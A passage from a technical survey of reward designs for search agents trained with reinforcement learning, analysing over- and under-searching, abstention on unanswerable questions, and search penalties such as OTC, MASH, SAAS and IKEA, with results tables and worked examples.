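The first trend follows from the group comparison. On hard questions, attempts that include a search are right more often than attempts from memory, so they get higher advantages and the agent learns to search by default. Searching is the right choice for most questions, since the agent could answer only 12.7% of them without it at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300.

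The redundant searches need a different explanation, because an extra search adds no reward if the answer would have been right anyway. But it isn't penalized either, so an agent that cannot tell whether it has enough evidence does best to search again in case it helps. If the final answer is right, training reinforces the redundant searches too, as with the third query in the fragrance example.

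The 50% figure may not carry over to other agents. The earlier figure of 27.3% was for a different agent, Search-R1, and counted searches made when it could already have answered correctly. The definitions also differ, because an agent can have sufficient evidence and still misread it.

Agents trained this way also stop searching too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites the SeekBench benchmark, in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. Yang and colleagues induced the same behaviour by adding eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the corpus. Search-R1 went from 2.49 searches per question to 1.89 because it tended to stop once a passage stated an answer, although it could still have found the true source. The same reward is compatible with both too much and too little searching because it depends only on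 a matching answer, whether the agent had the evidence three searches earlier or never had it.

### Adding a search tool to an existing model

The comparisons so far vary the model's training. Xie and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and switched its search tool on and off, which isolates the effect of being able to search. Their test set, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions. Half have no answer, and the other half are answerable questions similar in subject and length. Nine models responded to every question, first from memory and then with up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. A language model judged the responses and agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100.

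Xie and colleagues report that with search, the models' accuracy on answerable questions rose by 13.3 percentage points (24.0% in relative terms), while the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer fell by 7.0 points (12.8%).

| | Answerable questions right, search off → on | Unanswerable questions declined, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models, as printed | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |
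| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% → 54.2% | 60.8% → 27.5% |
| Average of the other eight | 58.0% → 70.7% | 52.7% → 50.2% |

The printed 54.7% is slightly too high, because the nine models' individual results average about 54%. More than half of the remaining fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The fall averages 2.5 points across the other eight, and Kimi-K2 declined to answer slightly more often with search than without. Accuracy, however, improved in every model.

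Search can turn a good response into a bad one. When asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 answered from memory that none exist. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

The prompt again had a larger effect than the tool. When Xie and colleagues told six of the models that a question might be unanswerable, the rate at which they correctly declined with search rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Within a conversation, GPT-4o-mini declined fewer unanswerable questions after a run of answerable ones, but not after a run of unanswerable ones. Seeing answerable questions seems to encourage answering even without training.

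### What happens as the search limit rises

Xie and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o4-mini its own web search tool and raised the maximum number of search turns from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search, peaked at a limit of about seven and then levelled off. The rate of correct declining fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. The average of the two rates was 57.4% without search, 60.85% with a limit of three and 60.05% with a limit of 19, so raising the limit beyond three brought no overall gain.

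To measure the expense, they define tokens per correct response:

tokens per correct response = total cost of all questions / number of correct responses,

where the cost of one question is g + 0.25x + 500n. Here g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads, including retrieved passages, and n is the number of searches. Declining an unanswerable question counts as a correct response. For o4-mini the figure rose from 722 without search to 4,661 at a limit of three and 9,120 at a limit of 19.

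Xie and colleagues give each search a weight of 500, which looks like an arithmetic error. They derive it from prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million written tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 written tokens, so the measure makes searching look far cheaper than it was.

The measure also has problems as a training target. It is an average, and for all nine models it was lowest with search switched off (382 on average, against 765 with search). An agent trained to minimize it might never search, even when searching would be well worth it. On answerable questions, the measure also scores a fabricated answer the same as an honest "I don't know", as the correctness-only reward does.

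Xie and colleagues measured unnecessary searches more directly. For questions that six models handled correctly, they removed searches from the end of each trajectory to find the smallest number that still gave a correct response. The models made 0.62 searches per question on average, and about 0.36 would have been enough. The paper reports the excess as 70.5% of the searches needed, which is about 40% of the searches made.

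### Poor results and explicit evidence of ignorance

When the corpus was worse, the models responded mainly by searching much more. With a collection of web pages from which the Wikipedia content had been removed, the six models used 3.6 times as many tokens per correct response as with current Wikipedia (2,607 against 733). Accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, and the rate of correct declining barely changed. With live web search, accuracy was slightly higher (72.3%) and the models declined less often (46.5%).

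The content of the passages made a far bigger difference. Xie and colleagues sorted the retrieved passages into those that suggested an answer and those that indicated the question had none. For unanswerable questions, the models declined 89% to 99% of the time when every passage indicated there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when every passage suggested one. Passages indicating there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for these questions, because people seldom write pages about things nobody knows.

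Part of that contrast may come from the questions rather than the passages. Many texts explain that a famous unsolved problem is unsolved, and models may also recognize such a problem more easily. In a more direct test, Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question explaining why the information was unavailable, and correct declining rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the search engine often ranked these documents too low for the models to see them, so the true effect of reading such a passage probably lies between this small rise and the earlier contrast.

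### How recent agents behave

Newer and larger models are still less reliable at holding back than at acting. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that involve tools such as email, files and bookings. The agent should complete the task in one version of each pair but not in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. A pair counts only if the agent gets both versions right, so agents that always act or always refuse score zero.

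Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should not. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Later Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back.

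AGENTABSTAIN does not compare models before and after training, so it cannot show that rewards caused the gap. It does suggest that agents often fail to act on warning signs. In the tasks where the problem appeared only during execution, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

A search experiment distinguishes more clearly between noticing bad results and acting on them. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replaced search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions and gave agents eight actions per question. After each result, they asked the model, on a copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The models called the bad results useless 97% to 100% of the time but mostly kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, but stopped to answer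 at that point on only one. When the program forced the model to answer there, it was right on 114.

Claude Sonnet 5 did better, and its decisions partly followed the evidence, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the five-result rule would have stopped it. Search-R1 also used its whole budget on 45% of the questions with a failing source, and on another 27% it answered from memory after one or two searches. Search-R1 was no more likely to stop after a long run of failures than after a short one. Models without its training had the same weakness, so the correctness-only reward cannot be the only cause, but that reward did not fix the problem.

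The experiment tests when agents stop to answer and gives no credit for declining, so some persistence was reasonable. Zhang, Wan and colleagues also planted every failure, so the results may not carry over to search tools that fail on their own. When the planted passages were on topic but lacked the answer, agents still stopped on at most 23% of questions after five useless results. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) likewise found that useful evidence often appeared early and was followed by many more searches that added little. The best of its six agents made far fewer redundant queries.

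Zhang, Wan and colleagues also tried stating in the prompt a penalty of 0.05 per call and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still did not answer until their last action, and did no better than when they were given only the number of actions left.

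## Charging for every search

A correctness-only reward doesn't penalize redundant searches, so the obvious remedy is to add a penalty for each search. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) went step by step through 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of long tasks that need several tools, and found that 68% of all tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence. A penalty doesn't have to lower accuracy. In *Search-G1* (2026), removing the search penalty from the reward made the agent search more and answer fewer questions correctly.

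A developer can subtract a fixed penalty c for each search, but the best-known designs reduce the reward for a correct answer with each additional search.

### The OTC reward

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC* (Optimal Tool Calls), assume that for each question and each model there is a smallest number of searches that leads to a correct answer. Nobody knows this number in advance, so they estimate it from the agent's own attempts. Let n be the number of searches in a trajectory, n_min the fewest searches in any correct trajectory for the same question, and M the maximum number of searches allowed. A correct answer then earns a discounted reward d:

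- d = cos(πn / (2n + M)) if n_min = 0
- d = sin(πn / (n + n_min)) if n_min is 1 or more

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however few searches the agent made. Both formulas give 1 when n = n_min. If n_min = 1, a correct trajectory with two searches gets sin(2π/3) = 0.87, and one with three gets 0.71.

These formulas belong to the group-relative version of OTC, which compares several attempts at each question. Wang and colleagues also carry n_min over from one pass through the training questions to the next, so it can never rise. A single lucky guess from memory sets it to 0 permanently. Their PPO version has only one attempt at each question, so it applies the cosine formula in every case and penalizes necessary searches as well as redundant ones.

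One test question was whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. Search-R1 looked up each man and then searched for the whole question. The PPO agent put both names in one query, and the group-relative agent answered from memory. All three correctly answered "yes".

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the search term to the correctness reward instead of multiplying the two. The model then earned more by searching less, without answering correctly. This can happen because training compares a group of attempts at the same question. When every attempt fails, the additive rewards differ only by the number of searches, so training reinforces the attempt that searched least. Under multiplication, all the failures earn 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group. That protects necessary searches on hard questions, but it also prevents OTC from teaching an agent to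 give up early on a hopeless one.

The discount can make the best policy less accurate. If a model is right 70% of the time from memory and 75% of the time after one search, then at d = 0.9 searching has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, compared with 0.70 for answering from memory. The best policy therefore skips the search and loses five percentage points of accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that the discount leaves the best policy's accuracy unchanged, but their proof concludes that this accuracy is 1, so it covers only a model that could get every question right.

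### Two harsher charges

*MASH* (Modeling Abstention via Selective Help-seeking; Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) compares the OTC penalty with two harsher ones. Exponential decay multiplies the reward by a fixed factor b for every search beyond the minimum, so the multiplier is d = b^(n − n_min). The paper sets b to 0.5 for Natural Questions and to 0.8 for the two multi-hop sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. OTC-Strict follows the OTC formula, except that every attempt that searched gets a reward of 0 if any attempt answered correctly without searching.

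For a question that some trajectory answered from memory, with a limit of five searches, a correct answer earns:

| Searches made | OTC | Decay, b = 0.8 | Decay, b = 0.5 | OTC-Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0 |

The columns have exactly the same effect in some groups, even though they look very different. Suppose all five attempts at a question are right, one from memory and four after a single search. The standard group-relative formula gives the attempt from memory an advantage of +2 and each of the others −0.5 in every column, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the charge.

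The size of the penalty for searching matters when some attempts are wrong. Suppose two attempts answer from memory and one is right, while three attempts search once and two are right. Under OTC, the attempts from memory average a reward of 0.5 and those that search average 0.6, so training favours searching. Under OTC-Strict, the attempts that search get no reward, so training favours answering from memory.

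OTC-Strict can reward answering from memory more than searching, even on questions the model usually gets wrong from memory. Gul and colleagues sample 16 attempts per question. Suppose eight of them answer from memory, each with a 0.2 chance of being right, and a search would raise this chance to 0.6. At least one of the eight is right in 83% of such groups, and then every attempt that searches earns 0. An attempt that searches therefore earns about 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.10 on average, compared with 0.2 for an attempt from memory. The shift towards memory also reinforces itself, because the more attempts rely on memory, the more likely it is that at least one of them is right.

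### Tool productivity

To compare agents that differ in both accuracy and searches, Wang and colleagues introduced a measure called tool productivity:

tool productivity = number of correct answers / total number of searches.

An agent that answers 45% of questions correctly with an average of 3.3 searches per question scores about 0.14 when accuracy is divided by average searches. This ratio is undefined for an agent that never searches, and it grows without limit as searches approach zero. Gul and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring each correct answer 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of searches used, and each wrong answer 0, then averaging over all questions. An agent that never searches then gets a score equal to its accuracy.

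In this second version, one search halves the value of a correct answer, whereas OTC takes off only 10%. Gul and colleagues also used the second version to choose which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) to test, except for Search-R1, where they used accuracy. High productivity scores for their agents therefore partly reflect this selection, and the separate figures for accuracy and number of searches are more informative.

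### Results with search on

Wang and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA together, allowing up to four searches per question. With PPO, Qwen2.5-7B searched much less than Search-R1, with almost no change in exact-match accuracy. On Natural Questions, searches per question fell from 3.28 to 1.04 and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.6%. On HotpotQA, searches fell from 3.74 to 1.46 and accuracy rose from 38.0% to 38.3%. But the 3-billion-parameter model lost almost five points on Natural Questions (from 40.3% to 35.5%) as its searches fell from 1.74 to 1.01.

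The original abstract reports a reduction in searches of up to 73.1%. That figure compares an OTC agent trained with a group-relative algorithm to a Search-R1 agent trained with PPO, so the agents differ in training algorithm as well as reward. A later version, retitled *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, gives 68.3%, which matches the reduction when both agents are trained with PPO.

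Gul and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B base model on each dataset separately. A language model judged the test answers, so the accuracies are higher than exact match would give. Their MASH agents had a warm start, unlike the agent labelled "OTC". Each cell shows accuracy and the average number of searches.

| Agent | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without search | 26.0%, 0 | 26.5%, 0 | 9.2%, 0 |
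| Search-R1 | 57.3%, 1.00 | 56.3%, 3.00 | 45.4%, 2.98 |
| OTC | 58.9%, 1.00 | 44.8%, 0.81 | 39.6%, 1.57 |
| MASH, OTC charge | 59.8%, 1.00 | 55.4%, 1.14 | 46.0%, 1.60 |
| MASH, OTC-Strict | 56.4%, 0.64 | 53.3%, 1.10 | 46.2%, 1.64 |
| MASH, decay | 54.4%, 0.65 | 53.8%, 1.07 | 44.3%, 1.53 |

On Natural Questions, the agent trained with the OTC charge made exactly one search per question, the same as Search-R1, which has no charge for searching. If every correct attempt in a group searches once, then n_min is 1 and OTC does not charge for that search. The warm start made attempts without a search more common, but the agent still ended up searching once per question. A 10% charge is small compared with what a search adds for this model, which answers only 26% of the questions correctly without a search tool.

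OTC-Strict did change the agent's behaviour. The agent answered 36% of Natural Questions from memory and got 57.4% of those right, compared with 55.8% of the questions where it searched. It evidently skipped the search on questions it was more likely to get right, because a model answering everything from memory would have been right far less often. Overall accuracy was 2.5 points below the OTC agent's. Since the agent saved 0.36 searches per question, the trade increases total reward only if the penalty for a search is more than about 0.07 of the reward for a correct answer.

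On HotpotQA, accuracy fell much less for each search saved. Search-R1 used all three of its allowed searches on almost every question and reached 56.3% accuracy. The OTC-Strict agent reached 53.3% with 1.10 searches, so it is the better choice if the penalty for each search is more than about 0.016 of a correct answer.

The harsher charge does not explain the improvement on HotpotQA, however, because the lenient OTC charge did slightly better with the same warm start (55.4% with 1.14 searches). Without the warm start, the OTC agent searched exactly once on 80% of the questions and got only 40% of those right. It hardly ever searched twice, although a two-hop question often needs a second query that depends on the first result. With the warm start and the same charge, the agent searched twice or more on 35% of the questions.

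### Why agents stop searching

The warm start in MASH teaches the small model to vary its number of searches, but not when to search. Gul and colleagues took 1,000 questions per dataset and randomly assigned each one zero, one or two searches. They then had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, produce trajectories with exactly that many searches, and kept a correct one where possible. About 35% of the resulting examples still had wrong answers. After training on them, the small model searched about as often on questions from Natural Questions that it always got right as on those it always got wrong. It learned when to search only during the reinforcement learning that followed.

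Without this warm-start stage, training under the harsh charges often collapsed. On HotpotQA, the OTC-Strict agent stopped searching and its accuracy fell to 27.0%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, both harsh charges led to zero searches and an accuracy of about 10%. The exception was Natural Questions, where OTC-Strict without a warm start reached 52.4% accuracy with an average of 0.49 searches. One search is usually enough there, so even an agent with no practice gets some reward from searching. On multi-hop questions, its early searches probably fail too often to earn more reward than lucky guesses. Once no attempt in a group searches, training has nothing to compare the guesses with, so the agent cannot learn to search again.

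The lenient charge can also make an agent almost stop using tools. Ye and colleagues rebuilt OTC for the newer Qwen3.5 models, with web search and three other tools. The 27-billion-parameter agent fell to 0.01 tool calls per attempt after step 300. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter agents did not collapse, but the 4-billion one searched too little on questions outside its training set. On HotpotQA, it made 0.77 calls per question, down from 2.89 before training, and its success rate fell from 45.2% to 30.6%. On GAIA, the same agent halved its calls without losing accuracy, so a charge that removes mostly unnecessary searches on long tasks can remove necessary ones on short tasks. Ye and colleagues propose a rival method and tested their own version of OTC, but small differences in the code are unlikely to explain such a complete collapse.

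Ye and colleagues attribute this kind of collapse to two problems. An agent can avoid the charge by making no calls, and when every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, the charge no longer separates them. They also criticize the moving benchmark in OTC, because n_min falls as the agent's attempts get shorter, and the charge for the same number of searches rises. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) argue that a charge strong enough to stop needless tool calls on easy tasks can also impair the agent on hard ones. They add that when every attempt in a group is right, those with more tool calls than average get a negative advantage, as the four correct searches did in the example above. Training then makes everything the model wrote in those attempts less likely, including sound reasoning. Fang and Sun see this as a cause of unstable training, and they limit how far the efficiency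 signal can count against a correct answer. Tang and colleagues charge only for searches the question did not need.

### Treating a search request as declining

Gul and colleagues had a second reason for penalizing searches. If an agent searches only when it can't answer from memory, a search request is a sign that it doesn't know the answer. They therefore removed the search tool from the trained agent and counted any attempt to search as declining. With this method, training doesn't have to reward "I don't know", and nobody has to find out beforehand which questions the model can answer. The first version of the paper had a bolder title, *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*.

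They prove a condition for when the best policy would answer without searching. It must do so exactly when its highest achievable accuracy from memory exceeds the highest expected reward it could get with any number of searches. For a single search, with p₀ the chance of being right from memory and p₁ the chance after searching, the condition is

p₀ > d·p₁.

This is the same comparison that Ding and colleagues use for a model that may retrieve once. It is not a test of whether p₀ is high. The agent compares memory with search, so its decision depends on the search engine too. With d = 0.8:

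| Right from memory (p₀) | Right after a search (p₁) | Value of searching | With search removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.76 | Declines |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.72 | Declines |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 | Answers |

The agent declines the question in the first row, which it would probably have answered correctly, and answers the one in the last row, which it will probably get wrong. A reliable system should be most willing to decline questions like the last one, which is hard both from memory and with search.

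The agent trained under Gul and colleagues' lenient search charge is an extreme example of the first error. It searched for every question in Natural Questions, and when the search tool was removed, it declined almost all of them, including those it could have answered from memory.

### A helper that is always right

If a search request signals that the agent doesn't know the answer, it should still do so when the search engine improves. Gul and colleagues tested this by replacing the search engine with an oracle that returns the correct answer. Under their condition, the agent should still answer from memory when it is confident enough, because asking reduces the reward. But within the first 50 training steps, every agent was asking for help on every question, on all three datasets and under all three charges.

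Gul and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because always asking is easy to discover and few attempts from memory are right early in training. But their formulas have a more basic problem. If every attempt in a group asks once, n_min is 1 and each attempt earns the full reward, even under OTC-Strict, which sets the reward to 0 only if some attempt was right without asking. An agent that always asks therefore earns 1 on every question, and no other policy can earn more.

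The proof doesn't cover this because it treats a trajectory's discount as fixed, but in training the discount depends on the agent's other attempts. A search penalty set in advance would prevent this, although the agent would still have to discover that it can answer some questions without searching.

An ordinary retriever sometimes fails, and a correct answer from memory can then stand out from the failed searches. Gul and colleagues conclude that the retriever's errors were crucial to getting a selective agent. This dependence is awkward for developers, because a better search engine may make the agent's search requests a weaker sign of what it knows.

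### Comparison with a model trained to decline

When training goes as intended, the strongest comparison for the method is with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely than the other. Unlike MASH, the DPO version uses labels showing which questions the model knew before training. To make them, Gul and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from the untrained model. For known questions, they marked the correct answer as the better response and "I abstain" as the worse one, and they reversed the two for the rest.

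| | Natural Questions: accuracy, precision | HotpotQA: accuracy, precision | 2WikiMultiHopQA: accuracy, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASH, OTC-Strict | 20.9%, 57.4% | 17.3%, 59.9% | 4.6%, 32.5% |
| DPO | 22.3%, 56.2% | 19.9%, 53.1% | 3.3%, 31.6% |

These figures mean that, out of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the MASH agent answers 289, getting 173 right and 116 wrong. The DPO model answers 375, getting 199 right and 176 wrong. DPO gives 26 more correct answers and 60 more errors, so it is the better choice only if the harm from an error is less than about 0.43 times the benefit of a correct answer.

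Part of this difference comes from the threshold for counting a question as known. Gul and colleagues set it at an accuracy of 0.1 across ten samples, so DPO learned to answer many questions that the model usually got wrong. A stricter threshold would presumably have raised DPO's precision and lowered its accuracy. MASH's advantage in precision also depends on the model. On HotpotQA, MASH had higher precision than DPO with Qwen2.5-7B (60.7% against 48.3%) but lower precision with Qwen3-4B (53.6% against 60.8%), where it answered more questions correctly.

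A more direct test uses only questions that the untrained model got right in all ten samples or in none. A good agent answers the questions that model always got right and declines the ones it never got right.

| HotpotQA | Declined, never right before training | Declined, always right before training |
|---|---|---|
| MASH, OTC-Strict | 91% | 31% |
| DPO | 86% | 12% |

The MASH agent's searches partly reflect what it can answer from memory. Before reinforcement learning, its warm-started version searched about 8 points more often on HotpotQA questions it never got right than on those it always got right. Reinforcement learning widened the gap to 60 points, without any labels on the questions. DPO separates the two kinds of question better, with a gap of 73 points, mainly because the MASH agent searches on almost a third of the questions it always got right. The reward explains some of these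 searches, since a search can raise the expected reward even when the model has a good chance of answering correctly without it, as long as it improves that chance enough to outweigh the search penalty.

### Performance on unfamiliar questions

The signal weakened when Gul and colleagues tested agents on other datasets. The OTC-Strict agent trained on HotpotQA had a 52-point gap between unknown and known questions on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. The DPO agent had gaps of 68 and 66 points, respectively. It also answered more questions correctly than the OTC-Strict agent, with 24.4% against 18.3% on Natural Questions and 41.6% against 30.5% on TriviaQA.

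When Gul and colleagues trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA instead, the MASH signal failed on Natural Questions. The agent declined 40% of the questions it never got right and about the same share of those it always got right, a gap of 0.05 points, so its search requests didn't indicate whether it could answer from memory. An agent trained with DPO on the same questions kept a gap of 29 points. The researchers suspect that the MASH agent had learned shortcuts specific to 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions are highly artificial. An agent can evidently learn which kinds of question call for a search in its training set without learning to recognize gaps in its memory.

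With the search tool switched back on, the HotpotQA-trained MASH agent answered 51.2% of Natural Questions and 67.6% of TriviaQA correctly, about 26 points more than DPO on average. DPO had no search tool, so the gap doesn't measure which model better separates the questions it can answer unaided from those it can't. The gap still matters to users, who can get answers from the MASH agent to many questions that DPO could only decline.

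### After a failed search

A search request means "I can't answer this from memory", at least on questions like those in training. To mean declining in general, it would also have to cover questions that search can't answer. An agent with the search tool has to decide what to do if the passages it retrieves don't help, but when the tool is removed, the attempt ends at the request and the agent never faces that decision.

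None of the three charges gives the agent a reason to decline when its searches find nothing, because they only reduce the reward for correct answers, which leaves the answering threshold at zero. Suppose the agent has searched twice without finding anything and has a guess with a 5% chance of being right. Under OTC, with n_min = 0, guessing earns 0.77 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 on average, and declining earns nothing. Only OTC-Strict could reduce the guess's average reward to zero, if another attempt had answered from memory, and declining would still be no better.

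On HotpotQA, the OTC-Strict agent was right on only 45% of the questions where it searched at least twice. These are the questions it found hardest, and where the option to decline would help users most. Removing the search tool doesn't give the agent that option, because the agent then declines all of these questions, including the 45% it would have answered correctly with search.

Yang and colleagues found that the released Search-R1 agent, whose reward has the same gap, declined 5 to 15 points less often than its base model on all seven of their question sets. The search tool won't prompt the agent to decline either, because, according to Chandradevan and colleagues, it cannot detect its own failures. In experiments, they added a prediction of failure so that the tool could refuse, and the wording of the refusal affected whether the agent declined.

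Adding unanswerable questions to the training set while keeping the same reward would not help either. The charge applies only to correct answers, so every attempt at these questions would earn 0, with or without searches. Yet searching less on them would save a lot. Xie and colleagues found that, for most of their models, answering unanswerable questions used more resources than any other behaviour, as the models kept searching for something that did not exist.

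## Charging only for searches that were not needed

A uniform search penalty is as large for the second query of a two-hop question as for a query about something the model already knows. When Tang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for search calls, the agent searched far less. It also answered fewer questions correctly than an agent rewarded only for correct answers, and training collapsed around step 250.

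The agent's need to search also changes during training. The share of questions it could answer without search nearly doubled between steps 100 and 300, so a list of known questions made at step 100 would miss about half of those it knew at step 300. Tang and colleagues' method, SAAS, therefore re-estimates the need for a search each time a question comes up.

### Estimating need from paired trajectories

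The agent attempts each training question eight times, four times with the search tool and four times without it. SAAS then gives the question one of three labels:

- No search needed: at least two attempts without the tool are right.
- Search needed: no attempt without the tool is right, but at least one with it is.
- Undetermined: exactly one attempt without the tool is right, or all eight fail.

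If a question needs search, SAAS sets n_min to the fewest searches in any correct trajectory among the current attempts. OTC uses a similar minimum but carries it over from earlier passes.

The basic reward is the F1 overlap with the reference answer. As in OTC, only a correct answer carries a search charge, and here it must be fully correct. With c = 0.05, such an answer after n searches earns:

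- 1 − cn if no search was needed
- 1 − c(n − n_min) if search was needed
- 1 if the need is undetermined

Training has two stages. The agent first learns from F1 alone until its validation score stops improving, and the charge begins only after that. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of searches rose to about 2.0 in the first stage and fell below 1.0 in the second, while F1 dipped slightly and then held steady.

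### One question through the formulas

Suppose the agent never names McComb when it attempts the fragrance question without the search tool. In four attempts with the tool, it answers wrongly after one search and correctly after two, three and four. The question is then labelled as needing search, and n_min is 2. The table also shows the rewards these four attempts would receive if the attempts without the tool had led to a different label.

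| Attempt with the search tool | Search needed | No search needed | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches, right | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Three searches, right | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Four searches, right | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 |
| One search, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In SAAS, the four attempts with search are compared only with each other. If search was needed, their advantages are +0.70, +0.58, +0.45 and −1.73. If it wasn't, they are almost the same, at +0.71, +0.57, +0.44 and −1.72.

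For correct answers, the two formulas always differ by the constant c × n_min. This constant cancels when training compares one correct attempt with another, so it only changes the gap in reward between correct and wrong attempts. If some attempt with access to the tool answers correctly without using it, n_min is 0 and the formulas are identical. Only the "undetermined" label makes a real difference, because it removes the charge.

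Four attempts also give a noisy estimate of how often the model can answer a question correctly from memory. A question that it answers correctly half the time gets the label "no search needed" in 69% of groups, even if a search would make the answer nearly certain. The small penalty limits the harm. If a search raises the chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected reward for searching is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 after the penalty, compared with 0.5 for answering from memory, so an ideal agent would still search.

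### Accuracy and searches under SAAS

Tang and colleagues tested SAAS on seven question sets. They compared it with Search-R1, with an agent they trained on F1 alone, and with *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which checks each step. Each cell shows average accuracy, as judged by a language model, and searches per question.

| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2%, 1.47 | 42.9%, 1.25 |
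| HiPRAG | 43.6%, 1.89 | 49.8%, 2.19 |
| Trained on F1 alone | 46.5%, 2.26 | 50.2%, 2.94 |
| SAAS | 45.8%, 1.13 | 48.7%, 0.97 |

The agent trained on F1 alone is the most informative comparison, because its reward differs from SAAS's mainly in having no search charge. With the 7-billion-parameter model, SAAS made two-thirds fewer searches than that agent and was 1.5 percentage points less accurate. That is a good trade if avoiding a search is worth more than about 0.008 of a correct answer, which is well below the 0.05 charge used in training. HiPRAG was 1.1 points more accurate than SAAS but made 1.22 more searches per question, so it is the better choice only if avoiding a search is worth less than about 0.009 of a correct answer.

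Accuracy fell mainly on multi-hop questions, from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA and from 49.2% to 45.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It fell by at most 0.6 points on any of the three single-hop sets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent went from 3.86 searches per question to 1.18, and some of the searches it dropped were evidently useful. It also still searched unnecessarily on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 100% for the agent trained on F1 alone.

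Tang and colleagues also tested the 3-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed or changed. When the charge applied from the start, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. When the labels came from the model as it was before training, accuracy was 42.8%. Accuracy was also lower with thresholds of one, three and four correct attempts (43.1%, 43.7% and 43.0%) than with the method's threshold of two.

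These variants do not measure how much the labels add over a uniform penalty that also starts late and exempts wrong answers. By the algebra above, such a penalty would differ from SAAS mainly on undetermined questions.

### A bonus for answering from memory

Other researchers judge need without running paired attempts during training. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, trained an agent called IKEA with a bonus that shrinks with each search. After n searches, up to a maximum of three, the agent receives:

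- 1 + 0.6(1 − n/3) for a correct answer
- 0.05 for a wrong answer if it searched
- 0 for a wrong answer if it didn't search

A correct answer therefore earns 1.6 from memory, 1.4 after one search and 1.0 after three. Text in the wrong format earns −1.

The rule is the same for every question, so the agent has to learn from the training data when a search is worthwhile. Half of the questions Huang and colleagues used for training were "easy", meaning the model had answered them correctly from memory at least once in several samples, and half were "hard". The 3-billion-parameter agent made 1.07 searches per question when trained on this mix, 0.49 when trained on easy questions alone, and 1.44 when trained on hard ones alone.

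The reward of 0.05 for a wrong answer after searching keeps the agent from abandoning search when all its attempts fail. Without it, searches fell to 0.89 per question and average accuracy fell from 48.4% to a reported 43.2%. But that average includes a score of 0.21% on one dataset where the other versions scored 20% to 25%. If 0.21% is a misprint for 21%, the average was about 45.8%, and the drop in accuracy was about half the reported size.

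With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, IKEA reached 50.05% accuracy and averaged 0.91 searches per question, while Search-R1 reached 45.00% and averaged 1.85. IKEA averaged 0.67 searches on easy questions and 1.14 on hard ones, so it had learned some selectivity. The same reward produced much less selectivity in the other three models. The agent built on the 7-billion-parameter base model, for example, searched almost exactly once on every set of single-hop questions, easy or hard. Its accuracy was 51.10%, higher than the selective agent's, so a low search count and a good score don't prove that an agent searches only when it needs to.

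### Checking each step

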